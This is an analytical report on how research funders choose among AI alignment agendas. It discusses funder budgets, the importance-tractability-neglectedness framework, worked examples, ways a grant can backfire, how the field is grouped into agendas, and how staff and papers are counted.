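# How research funders should prioritize among competing alignment agendas

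## What funders of alignment research are choosing between

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety in which researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as work on building and deploying AI that follows its users' intentions, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The institute adds that methods which work on today's models may fail on the future models people worry about, which makes the field hard to fund.

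An alignment agenda is a programme of research with a shared idea of how to achieve alignment. For a funder, the assumptions an agenda needs in order to succeed matter more than its methods. Interpretability researchers try to read a neural network's internal computations, in the hope that a dangerous plan leaves traces a person can recognise. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, for instance by having two AI systems debate while a human judges. This approach assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and tends to do, and they are useful only to the extent that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour outside it. Researchers working on formal guarantees try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within stated bounds, which requires someone to state the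 bounds correctly. Agent foundations researchers develop theories of goals, agency and rational choice, mostly without experiments on current models, and they need enough time for the theory to mature.

Funders give money to teams, and a team's work doesn't always fit within a single agenda. For example, Scientist AI, one of the 60 projects that UK AISI announced, is part oversight and part transparency. It comes from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Somebody still had to decide that this kind of idea deserved money more than some other kind, and this report is about how to make that decision.

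### Who pays

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November by the grants platform Manifund, lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. The totals also include policy work and training programmes, so the budget for alignment research itself is much smaller.

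Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of the 2026 total. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its technical AI safety team, the part closest to alignment research, made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page on which the training programme MATS advertises fellowships with the team.

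Coefficient set out its priorities among agendas most clearly in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), published when it was still called Open Philanthropy. It offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites, half of them in adversarial testing, where one team tries to make a model misbehave and another tries to prevent it. It marked three areas as facing a high bar, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It warned that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking, and that the priorities would probably change.

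In 2026 Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant ever, up to $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant is four times the planned budget of the whole 2025 call. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a plan to use AI assistance to speed up alignment theory and rigorous experiments, with superintelligence as the target. The emphasis has clearly moved, although a new organisation is not quite the same as a new agenda.

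UK AISI funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded £27 million in its first round. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, shortlisted 101, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The fund prioritises breadth, and its winners come from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning. UK AISI states on its page for *The Alignment Project* that grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

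The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up, planned $10–20 million for the main track of its 2026 round and smaller sums for its Freedom and Fairness tracks. It divides the money by pooling the judgments of several recommenders. The round came to $63.13 million across 115 grants, according to Manifund's digest, far more than planned. The Freedom track, estimated at $2–4 million, received $31.22 million, more than twice the main track's total. Tallinn's stated priorities include off-switches, speed limits and liability laws for AI, and much of the money therefore goes to work that competes with alignment research for funding.

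ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, began with a single agenda, unlike the other funders. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme pursued quantitative safety guarantees because very little research effort had gone into them. ARIA then changed course, citing the rapid advance of frontier AI. It cancelled a strand that would have given £18 million to one non-profit for the programme's machine-learning work, and its revised thesis of May 2026 concentrates on mathematical assurance tools and their use in cybersecurity.

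Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, favours academic research and states its priorities in the topics of its calls for proposals. It gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give $20 million this year. Its three 2026 calls covered the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability, and safety among interacting AI systems. All three have closed, and as of 1 November Schmidt had announced no winners.

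AI companies fund alignment research in their own laboratories and through outside grants, and only the grants are easy to count. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project because, it said, no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and some ideas are better pursued elsewhere. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also helped to start a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts that fund at just over $10 million, and Manifund reports that it now appears to be winding down. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could give far more than both. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, spread over biological and cyber defence, young people's use of AI, and the safety of models themselves. The foundation has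 not yet published a list of those grants.

### A budget, a list and a deadline

Although these funders differ, none has enough money for everything it wants to support. The Alignment Project turned away more than nine in ten applicants.

The largest funders face a different shortage. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. A funder short of staff time has good reason both to favor methods that produce a rough ordering quickly and to distrust those that take up a lot of experts' time.

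AI progress determines how much time alignment research has, and nobody knows how much that is. Coefficient thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and Resolution thinks the same of superintelligence. Agendas differ greatly in how long they take. Open Philanthropy conceded in its 2025 call that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to produce usable techniques, whereas a better test for current models can be useful within months. A funder's view about timelines therefore implies a view about agendas, even if unstated. Coefficient hedges by having one team plan specifically for short timelines while the others, organised by theme, plan for a range of timelines.

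The field also has no agreed measure of success. A malaria charity can count deaths, but the outcome that matters in alignment is how future systems behave, and if a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is no record of which research prevented it. Funders can look at papers, benchmark results or techniques that companies adopt, but each of these measures favors some agendas over others. Agent foundations research will never do well on a benchmark for language models, for example, and its supporters would say that this doesn't count against it.

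### Scoring the options

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for choices like this one. The user lists the options, scores each on several criteria, decides how much each criterion should count, and combines the scores into a ranking. Comparing flats by rent, size and distance from work is a small version of it.

The best-known criteria among AI safety funders are importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). An alignment agenda's importance is the good that fully solving its problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given increase in resources would solve. To use it precisely, funders need to specify whether that increase is a percentage or a fixed sum. Neglectedness is how few resources the agenda already receives. If the three are suitably defined, multiplying them gives an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do.

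The framework was developed for choosing between whole causes, not between agendas within one. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* presents the criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness and illustrates them with lead poisoning. Lead causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, yet it drew only $10–15 million in annual philanthropy before Coefficient launched a fund for it. A study found that blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the authorities in Bangladesh acted against contaminated turmeric. Each criterion can therefore be tied to a measurement for lead, but for an alignment agenda only neglectedness comes close, and importance and tractability rest on judgment. Even among causes, Coefficient has come to put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to assess over the medium term.

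People in the field still score research areas this way. MATS lists "I/N/T" (importance, neglectedness, tractability) write-ups on possible grantmaking projects among the tasks of its fellows at Coefficient. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas on importance and tractability. In 2022, the machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated 12 areas of AI safety from one to three dots on all three criteria, with a line or two of reasons for each rating.

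| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (models that avoid gaining needless power) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty (models that report how sure they are) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
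| Trojan horse models (finding hidden behaviour) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for better political judgment | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine areas in this table get the top mark for importance and none gets the bottom one, so the other two columns settle most of the order. Power-averseness, honest AI, moral decision-making and cyberdefence tie at eight dots in total. Transparency, which includes what most people now call interpretability, shares last place with interpretable uncertainty at five. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that transparency already had plenty of money and a large community, and that it had always struggled to find a solid approach.

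Funders' later choices ran counter to these ratings. Three years later, seven of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's call fell under model transparency, and in 2026 Schmidt Sciences issued a separate call for interpretability. The field may have improved in the meantime, or the funders may never have agreed with the ratings. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

The reasons for the ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves. Hendrycks and Woodside gave cyberdefence the top rating for neglectedness because security researchers lack computing power, not because there are few of them. They based power-averseness's tractability rating partly on the fact that almost nobody had worked on it, so easy results remained. They predicted that the neglectedness rating for honest AI would soon be out of date. They had also limited the list to problems that researchers could study by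 experiment without making AI more capable as a side effect. Agent foundations is a body of theory, so it was not rated.

Scores in tables like this shape which projects get a closer look, but funders don't compute their budgets from them. Coefficient, for example, relies on individual judgment, and a typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. There are known reasons to distrust the scores. Adding or removing a third option can swap the order of two unchanged options, a problem called rank reversal. When criteria overlap, a single fact can count twice, as when an agenda looks tractable only because few people have tried it. Biased elicitation, a skewed way of collecting expert judgments, can let raters' general enthusiasm for an agenda affect all its scores before anyone combines them.

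## Deciding what the score should measure

A funder with another million dollars to give wants to know how much good the money would do for each agenda it could support. The good done by the next dollar is called marginal cost-effectiveness. It differs from an agenda's importance and from the funder's admiration for the people working on it, but either can influence a score if nobody says what the score is for. The ITN framework began as a rough guide to marginal cost-effectiveness and later became a formula for it. Funders make a mistake when they use the rough guide but cite the formula to justify it.

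### From a rough guide to a formula

The framework comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose research arm, GiveWell Labs, later became Coefficient Giving. GiveWell (2013) said it was looking for causes with unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. The EA Forum wiki's entry *ITN framework* credits the idea to GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. In 2014, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* spelled out the criteria: how much benefit a small, medium or large victory would bring, how likely victory was, and how many advocates were already pushing the same way.

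Karnofsky thought his team could tell enormously important policy areas from reasonably important ones, and those from relatively unimportant ones, but could say little more with confidence. He also saw that the criteria overlapped, since picturing a victory requires some idea of what is possible. So instead of multiplying the criteria together, he looked for causes that stood out on one and held up reasonably well on the other two compared with similar standouts.

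The mathematics came from Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose paper *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) was an attempt to value research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose the world has spent z on a problem, and an extra dollar now adds k/z to the chance of solving it this year. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. Cotton-Barratt noticed that B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He hadn't set out to reproduce the framework, and he took the match as some evidence for it.

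He tried a simplified version on nuclear fusion. He assumed spending of $5 billion a year, benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as today. This gave about $22 of benefit per dollar, which he thought was enough to justify a more careful calculation.

The version most people now use is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation, and it wanted to compare problems for people choosing what to work on. Its formula is:

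good done per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar)

Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the shared terms and leaves good done per extra dollar.

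Calculus makes the same point more compactly. Let I be the good done by solving the whole problem, R the resources it receives now, and p(R) the share of the problem that those resources solve. The next dollar is worth I × dp/dR. Multiplying and dividing by R turns this into

I × (R × dp/dR) × (1/R).

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) sets out essentially this decomposition. The middle term is tractability for a percentage increase in resources. Tractability for a fixed sum is dp/dR on its own. A funder who has estimated dp/dR should multiply it only by importance, because multiplying by neglectedness as well would count existing spending twice.

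### Three agendas, scored

Three invented agendas will serve as the example from here on. Importance is in arbitrary units of good, and spending is per year.

| Agenda | Importance | Share solved by doubling resources | Current spending | Good done per extra $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | $10m | 1 |
| B | 40 | 10% | $2m | 2 |
| C | 60 | 5% | $1m | 3 |

Doubling A's funding costs $10 million and solves a tenth of a problem worth 100 units, a gain of 10 units, or one per million dollars. Doubling B's costs $2 million and gains 4 units, or two per million. Doubling C's costs $1 million and gains 3 units, or three per million. A, the most important agenda, ranks last, and C, which looks hardest to make progress on, ranks first because it receives so little money.

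These scores are calculated as if every million spent on doubling an agenda's funding produced the same gain. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling solves the same share of the problem, the first extra million achieves more than the average one. The scores then become roughly 1.4, 2.3 and 3.0, which leaves the order unchanged. Either way, the scores apply only to the next million, so a ranking isn't enough to divide a whole budget.

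Real problems can differ by much more than this. 80,000 Hours notes that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming. It therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. If doubling the resources spent on a problem would solve 1% of it, the problem gets 4 points for solvability (80,000 Hours' term for tractability); 10% gets 6 and 100% gets 8. A problem that receives $100 million a year gets 6 points for neglectedness, one that receives $10 million gets 8, and one that receives $1 million gets 10. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

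If A gets 12 points for importance, its total is 26.0, against 26.6 for B and 27.0 for C. C's threefold lead over A is only one point on this scale, and rounding each factor to a whole number ties A and B at 26. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of 3 points or less as a close call and wants a gap of 4, a hundredfold difference, before it is reasonably confident, so by its standard this example has no clear winner.

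The scale also shows when scores can be added. Adding the dots that Hendrycks and Woodside gave to areas of AI safety can replace the formula only if one more dot means the same multiple in every column, which a scale of one to three dots doesn't guarantee.

### Whether the parts are easier to estimate than the whole

The formula is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt called the factorisation mathematically trivial but defended it, arguing that the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Caspar Oesterheld wrote in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017) that the product equals expected value under certain idealised definitions, but the factors then stop being heuristics, and the definitions probably don't describe how people apply them.

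There is a good case for skipping the factors altogether and estimating directly what the next million would buy. To score agenda B with the factors, a funder has to value a complete solution to B's problem, find out what everyone else spends on it, and guess what doubling that spending would achieve. With the direct estimate, the funder might find that the million would pay for two researchers and some computing time, with an even chance of producing a test that AI companies would adopt. The funder then has to value only that test, without considering the size of the whole problem. Other people's spending matters only if it changes what the money can buy, and nobody has to assume that returns diminish.

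A funder who has filled in all three factors has already made a direct estimate of the good more money would do, even if they feel unable to make one. Suppose they give B an importance of 40, expect a doubling of spending to solve 10% of the problem, and put current spending at $2 million. Together, those figures imply that another $1 million does 2 units of good. If the funder isn't confident enough to assert that result, they should doubt the inputs just as much.

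The main benefit of splitting the estimate into factors is that a funder can look up one of them, current spending. In technical AI safety, hardly anyone can say what share of the problem another $1,000 would solve. People feel somewhat more able to say how good a solution would be, what twice as many researchers could achieve and roughly how much money the field gets. An implausible number is also easier to spot in one factor than in the product. But the split helps less than it seems to, because the effect of doubling the researchers and the effect of another $1,000 both depend on how much it would take to solve the problem, which nobody knows.

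How much that helps depends on the alternative. 80,000 Hours accepts that comparing cost-effectiveness is sensible where studies of past work exist, but lists original research among the exceptions because no one knows how long a new discovery will take. Most alignment agendas fall under that exception, although a proposal to build a particular test or dataset may not.

Lizka Vaintrob is more worried about false comfort. In *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, Vaintrob (2025) warns that back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) can be "conclusion-laundering", in which authors turn their existing opinions into numbers without adding any information. Vaintrob trusts ITN estimates for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind that people can picture solving, such as malaria and diabetes. Alignment agendas are fairly similar in kind, but few people can picture any of them solved. Vaintrob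 advises checking the result with a very different sort of estimate, such as comparing what a new research group would produce within three years with a project the funder already understands.

An agenda is an approach to a problem, and it may be able to solve only part of that problem however much funding it gets. Vaintrob doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI down to about zero. If an agenda could remove at most a fifth of a danger, its importance is the value of removing that fifth, and its tractability is progress towards removing it. A funder who counts the whole danger under importance but only the agenda's own researchers under neglectedness will make both scores too high.

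### How far tractability can vary

People mostly guess at tractability, unlike the other two factors. There is an argument that it also varies less than they do, which would make errors in those guesses matter less.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability is the chance of eventual success divided by the natural logarithm of the resources success might take, measured as a multiple of today's resources. The logarithm is 2.3 for a problem that might take ten times today's resources and 13.8 for one that might take a million times. Mistaking one for the other therefore changes the score only about sixfold, provided the problem is solvable and might turn out to be easy.

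Thomas Kwa turned the idea into a rule of thumb that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, from 2022, assumes logarithmic returns and starts from a baseline problem that a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are at least that tractable. Even for a Mars colony or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kwa put the chance well above 10% with a thousand times the resources. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people rarely find one that is also important and neglected.

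The argument depends on logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect them in research. Suppose a field has many separate questions whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to the value of their answers. If researchers take the easiest questions first, each new batch of answers takes about ten times as much work as the one before and brings about the same benefit, which produces a logarithmic curve. He added that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Several alignment agendas are young, and some are aimed at one big result, so by his account the approximation is least reliable for them.

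Kwa named other exceptions. A problem may be impossible, or there may be no plan of attack, which is why physicists don't work on teleportation. A commenter on Kwa's post reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre of agent foundations work, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. Another commenter argued that extreme neglect can be a bad sign, having looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause and found no organisations to give money to. Funders would have the same difficulty with an alignment agenda that had no teams.

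The most awkward objection in that discussion compares "solve AI alignment" with "solve whatever part of alignment researchers will have solved by tomorrow". Today both involve the same people doing the same work with the same money, so the next dollar does the same good in both. The first is far more important, so it must be far less tractable. Kwa answered that the rule applies to people who don't know how hard a problem is, and anyone who can identify tomorrow's part already knows a lot about its difficulty. I think this answer is right, but a lot still depends on how the list divides the field.

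~~~

~~~

Even a correct hundredfold rule would do little to rank agendas. It helps when problems differ a millionfold in importance or funding, but the gaps within alignment are smaller, as the many top marks for importance in Hendrycks and Woodside's ratings suggest. In the example, C scores three times as high as A. If doubling C's resources would solve 1% of its problem instead of 5%, which is still within Kwa's range, C's score would fall from 3 to 0.6, moving it from first place to last.

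The rule can also mislead when the items on a list differ in breadth. Vaintrob describes a "cause-stuffing pump", in which someone redefines a plan to vaccinate 100 people to include 100,000 more whom nobody can reach because they live in a war zone. Importance rises a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes. If the scorer assumes that tractability can't have fallen by more than a hundredfold, the plan looks ten times better, although the money would go to the same 100 people. Broadening an agenda's description from "detect deception in language models" to "make superintelligence safe" inflates its score in the same way.

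### Thresholds and rising returns

The formula holds for any pattern of returns but, as MacAskill and colleagues show, low spending counts in an agenda's favour only if returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, R × dp/dR is constant, so tractability describes the problem and neglectedness describes how far along the returns curve it is. If every dollar achieves as much as the last, R × dp/dR grows in proportion to R and cancels the 1/R, so other funders' spending does not help predict what the next dollar will achieve.

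Some problems yield nothing until spending passes a threshold. One commenter on Kwa's post called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", a default for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, and gave the COVID vaccine as a case where people knew more. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could never have paid for developing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly could. The Global Priorities Project draws a similar contrast between problems of unknown difficulty and giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost people can estimate fairly well.

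Suppose agenda C needs $4 million a year before it can run any useful experiment, and would then solve 20% of its problem. Another $1 million achieves nothing, so C's score is zero. A grant of $3 million is enough to reach the threshold and achieves 12 units, or 4 per million, which is higher than any score in the table. Both scores are correct, so funders should always state the grant size they used to calculate a score. The smaller grant could still help if it leads other funders to supply the rest. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas and rising returns are more likely within organisations. A young agenda may consist of one organisation, so its returns could rise.

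An agenda can also make a lot of progress before it produces much value. The formula values each share of the problem equally, but a proof that covers 90% of an AI system's behaviour may be worth little if the danger lies in the other 10%. For agendas like this, a funder should ask how much a grant would raise the chance of finishing.

MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative that works for a curve of any shape. They multiply the average progress per dollar over the whole path to a solution by "leverage", the ratio of what the next dollar achieves to what the average dollar achieves. Leverage is one when returns are constant, and it can be far above one for an agenda just short of a threshold. But the funder has to estimate the total cost of a solution, and in alignment few numbers are harder to estimate.

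### Agendas that could do harm

An alignment grant can also speed up progress in AI capabilities. Research that makes models follow instructions better makes them more useful to customers, and an explanation of how a network computes something could help an engineer build a more capable network. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, the grant does harm that a score based on importance, tractability and neglectedness doesn't measure.

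Cotton-Barratt raises a version of this worry in a 2016 talk that compares doing good to mining for gold. Miners who discover dynamite before the drill will use dynamite and permanently destroy some of the gold. They would have had no reason to use dynamite if they had found the drill first. Similarly, an agenda that brings a dangerous discovery forward can do harm even if its own results are sound.

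A positive-only scale can't show that an agenda does harm. On 80,000 Hours' rubric, zero points for solvability still means that doubling the effort solves 0.01% of the problem, and the scale can't be extended to negative values because it is logarithmic. A scale of one to three dots can't show harm either. A harmful agenda ranks last at worst, and it will rank first if it is important and neglected enough. Hendrycks and Woodside left such agendas off their list, which keeps them out of the ranking but treats small and large side effects alike.

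Counting possible harm can change a score a lot. Suppose each $1 million given to agenda B has a one-in-four chance of speeding up AI capabilities enough to undo 10 units of good. The expected loss is 2.5 units and the gain is 2, so B's score should be −0.5, which ranks it below both agenda A and keeping the money.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. A commenter on Kwa's post reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, thought almost all the AI governance interventions he looked into were as likely to do net harm as net good. Research may backfire less often than governance work. AI companies also spend so much on capabilities that a $1 million alignment grant could arguably hardly speed them up, though this argument is less convincing for ideas than for money, since a single published technique can spread to every laboratory.

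The repair is to estimate the harm separately and subtract it:

net good per extra dollar = I × dp/dR − H,

where H is the expected harm per dollar, in the same units as the good. The subtraction has to come before any conversion to points. Marking down importance instead won't do, because a smaller positive number is still positive. And if solving the agenda's problem would itself be harmful, high tractability and low existing spending make the next dollar worse. A funder who can't put a single number on H can still write down a low and a high guess, and look harder at any agenda where the high guess would wipe out the gain.

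## Listing the agendas and counting who already works on them

Before a funder can score agendas, someone has to decide what counts as one, and the resulting list can determine which agenda ranks first. Hendrycks and Woodside divided AI safety into 12 areas, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had 21, and the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had 105.

### How recent maps divide the field

The coarsest recent map came out of a conference in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) sorted technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The areas contain 13 numbered subsections, one of which covers all of designing and building a safe system. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper,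 Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), also has 13 subsections, arranged differently. It made societal resilience, previously one subsection under control, a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also cut risk assessment from seven subsections to five. Both editions leave out policy research.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which Coefficient Giving funded, is far more detailed. Arb's team listed about 70 agendas, spent about two hours on each and linked to some 800 papers and posts. They left out misuse, policy and resilience, though resilience is one of the four main areas on the latest Singapore map. They also admit that they mostly find work that is already easy to write a paper about. In the review's *Methodology*, they say that work can be grouped into an agenda because of similar methods, similar aims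 or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They split and merged many entries, and they expect to need a different list in later years.

UK AISI organised its Alignment Project agenda by academic discipline so that an economist, for example, could go straight to the questions on game theory. Some headings have much more detail than others, but UK AISI warns in *Our priority research areas* that this is not a sign of importance and mostly reflects where its staff and collaborators have worked so far. Debate has its own entry in Arb's review, but in UK AISI's agenda it is an example within *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*. UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas the AI safety community underrates, so an area may be missing because UK AISI thinks others already cover it.

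### Why narrow entries win

80,000 Hours concedes that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. The finding is valid, but it misleads people who compare a narrow problem with a broad one, and anyone with a motive can make a problem look more pressing by redefining it.

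Of the three invented agendas, for example, A scored 1.0 and came last. Suppose A consists of two separate lines of work, A1 and A2. A1 receives only $2 million of A's $10 million, but doubling its funding would gain 7 of A's 10 units.

| Agenda | Gain from doubling resources | Current spending | Good done per extra $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (whole) | 10 | $10m | 1.0 |
| A1 | 7 | $2m | 3.5 |
| A2 | 3 | $8m | 0.4 |
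| B | 4 | $2m | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | $1m | 3.0 |

A1 now ranks first, although the research hasn't changed. An agenda's score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by spending, so splitting it produces at least one part that scores higher than the whole, unless all the parts score the same.

If a funder can pay for A1 without A2, A1 is the best buy in the table. But splitting A while leaving B and C whole makes the comparison unfair. If half of C's spending produced 2.5 of its 3 units, that half would score 5 and beat A1. Splitting can also mislead when the parts depend on each other. If nobody would trust A1's discoveries without A2's checks, funding A1 alone would achieve much less than the table indicates.

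Real maps of the field are just as uneven. The next table matches each of the five approaches from the start of this report to the closest heading in Arb's review, and counts the papers and posts Arb found there for the year to November 2025. Some work appears under more than one entry, so the larger totals may count it twice.

| Approach | Closest heading in Arb's review | Entries | Papers and posts |
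|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | White-box safety | 14 | 202 |
| Evaluations | Evals | 12 | 183 |
| Scalable oversight | Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 |
| Agent foundations | Agent foundations | 1 | 10 |
| Formal guarantees | Guaranteed-Safe AI | 1 | 5 |

Interpretability has 14 entries that could rank first, while agent foundations has one. Within interpretability, Arb found only three papers on "pragmatic interpretability", which uses simple tools on immediate safety problems. A funder who measured crowding by papers would think it 67 times as neglected as interpretability as a whole. This doesn't distort the ranking if the funder also lowers the estimate of importance to fit the narrower entry. 80,000 Hours therefore insists on assessing importance and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem.

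### Even shares of an arbitrary list

A list of agendas can influence even a funder who never scores them. People dividing money tend to spread it over whatever categories they see, so changing the categories changes how they divide it. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) asked graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among six bands of family income. One group saw five bands up to $75,000 and one above it. The other saw one band up to $75,000 and five above it. The first group gave 96% of the money to families earning $75,000 or less, and the second gave them 48%. The researchers had told both groups that the bands were arbitrary and that they could give any band 0%.

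Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated this in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, with 121 people at a university where financial aid was hotly debated. They got 95% and 49%. They then showed both sets of bands to another 98 people before each person used one, so that participants could see the categories were arbitrary. The gap hardly narrowed, with figures of 93% and 52%.

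A third experiment, in Fox, Bardolet and Lieb's *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (2005), is closer to a funder's job. Executive MBA students divided the capital of an imaginary company with three product divisions and six regional units. Its health-care division had only one unit. Students who divided the money among the three divisions gave health care a median of 33%, and those who divided it among the six units gave health care 20%. In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) found the same tendency in two experiments with experienced managers. They also found in company records that firms' real budgets lean towards equal shares across business units.

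Some versions of the effect are weaker or may not exist. *Partition dependence in consumer choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) found no clear sign of it in three experiments in which 300 people chose sweets from bowls. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated an older study of probability judgments, this time with 603 people, and confirmed most of its results, but with smaller effects.

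Knowledge of the subject seems to reduce the effect but not remove it. In one study that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb review, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study such judgments professionally, estimated the chance that their society would have more than 1,000 members in five years. Their median answer was 12% when this was one of five ranges on the form, and 27% when the form split it into four ranges.

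A grantmaker with a list of 70 agendas probably won't fund them all equally. Retirement savers offered a long list of funds tend to pick a few rather than spread their money evenly. But grouping the agendas under headings can lead a grantmaker to split the budget more evenly across the headings. MBA students who first divided their savings between two fund companies gave a property fund 38% when it was the only fund at its company, and 20% or 24% when the company had another fund.

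The Singapore maps show how much a budget could depend on the way agendas are grouped. If a funder split its budget equally among the subsections, risk assessment would get 54% under the 2025 edition and 38% under the 2026 edition. Splitting it equally among the areas would give risk assessment 33% and 25%. Few funders would divide money so mechanically, but one with weak views about the agendas will probably end up near one of these figures.

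### Counting people, money and papers

Neglectedness is harder to assess than it ought to be. Arb's team hoped *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) would help funders see what others had funded and for how much, but found this hard. They didn't collate public funding figures for the 2025 edition. That leaves counts of staff and papers, which give very different estimates of neglectedness.

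*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical field at about 600 full-time staff, up from about 300 in 2022. One commenter thought the count missed dozens of organisations. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, in which AI companies' post-training teams adjust a model's behaviour by correcting its outputs. If those people were among the 600, fewer than 100 would be left for all the other agendas combined. The two counts must use different definitions of the field.

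Counting papers instead of staff reverses the order. Arb found 18 papers on iterative alignment and 44 on sparse coding, a branch of interpretability that breaks a network's activity down into recognisable features. Yet sparse coding must have far fewer staff, because the whole field outside post-training has only about 600 people. Company teams publish little of what they do, so a count of papers makes their agendas look neglected.

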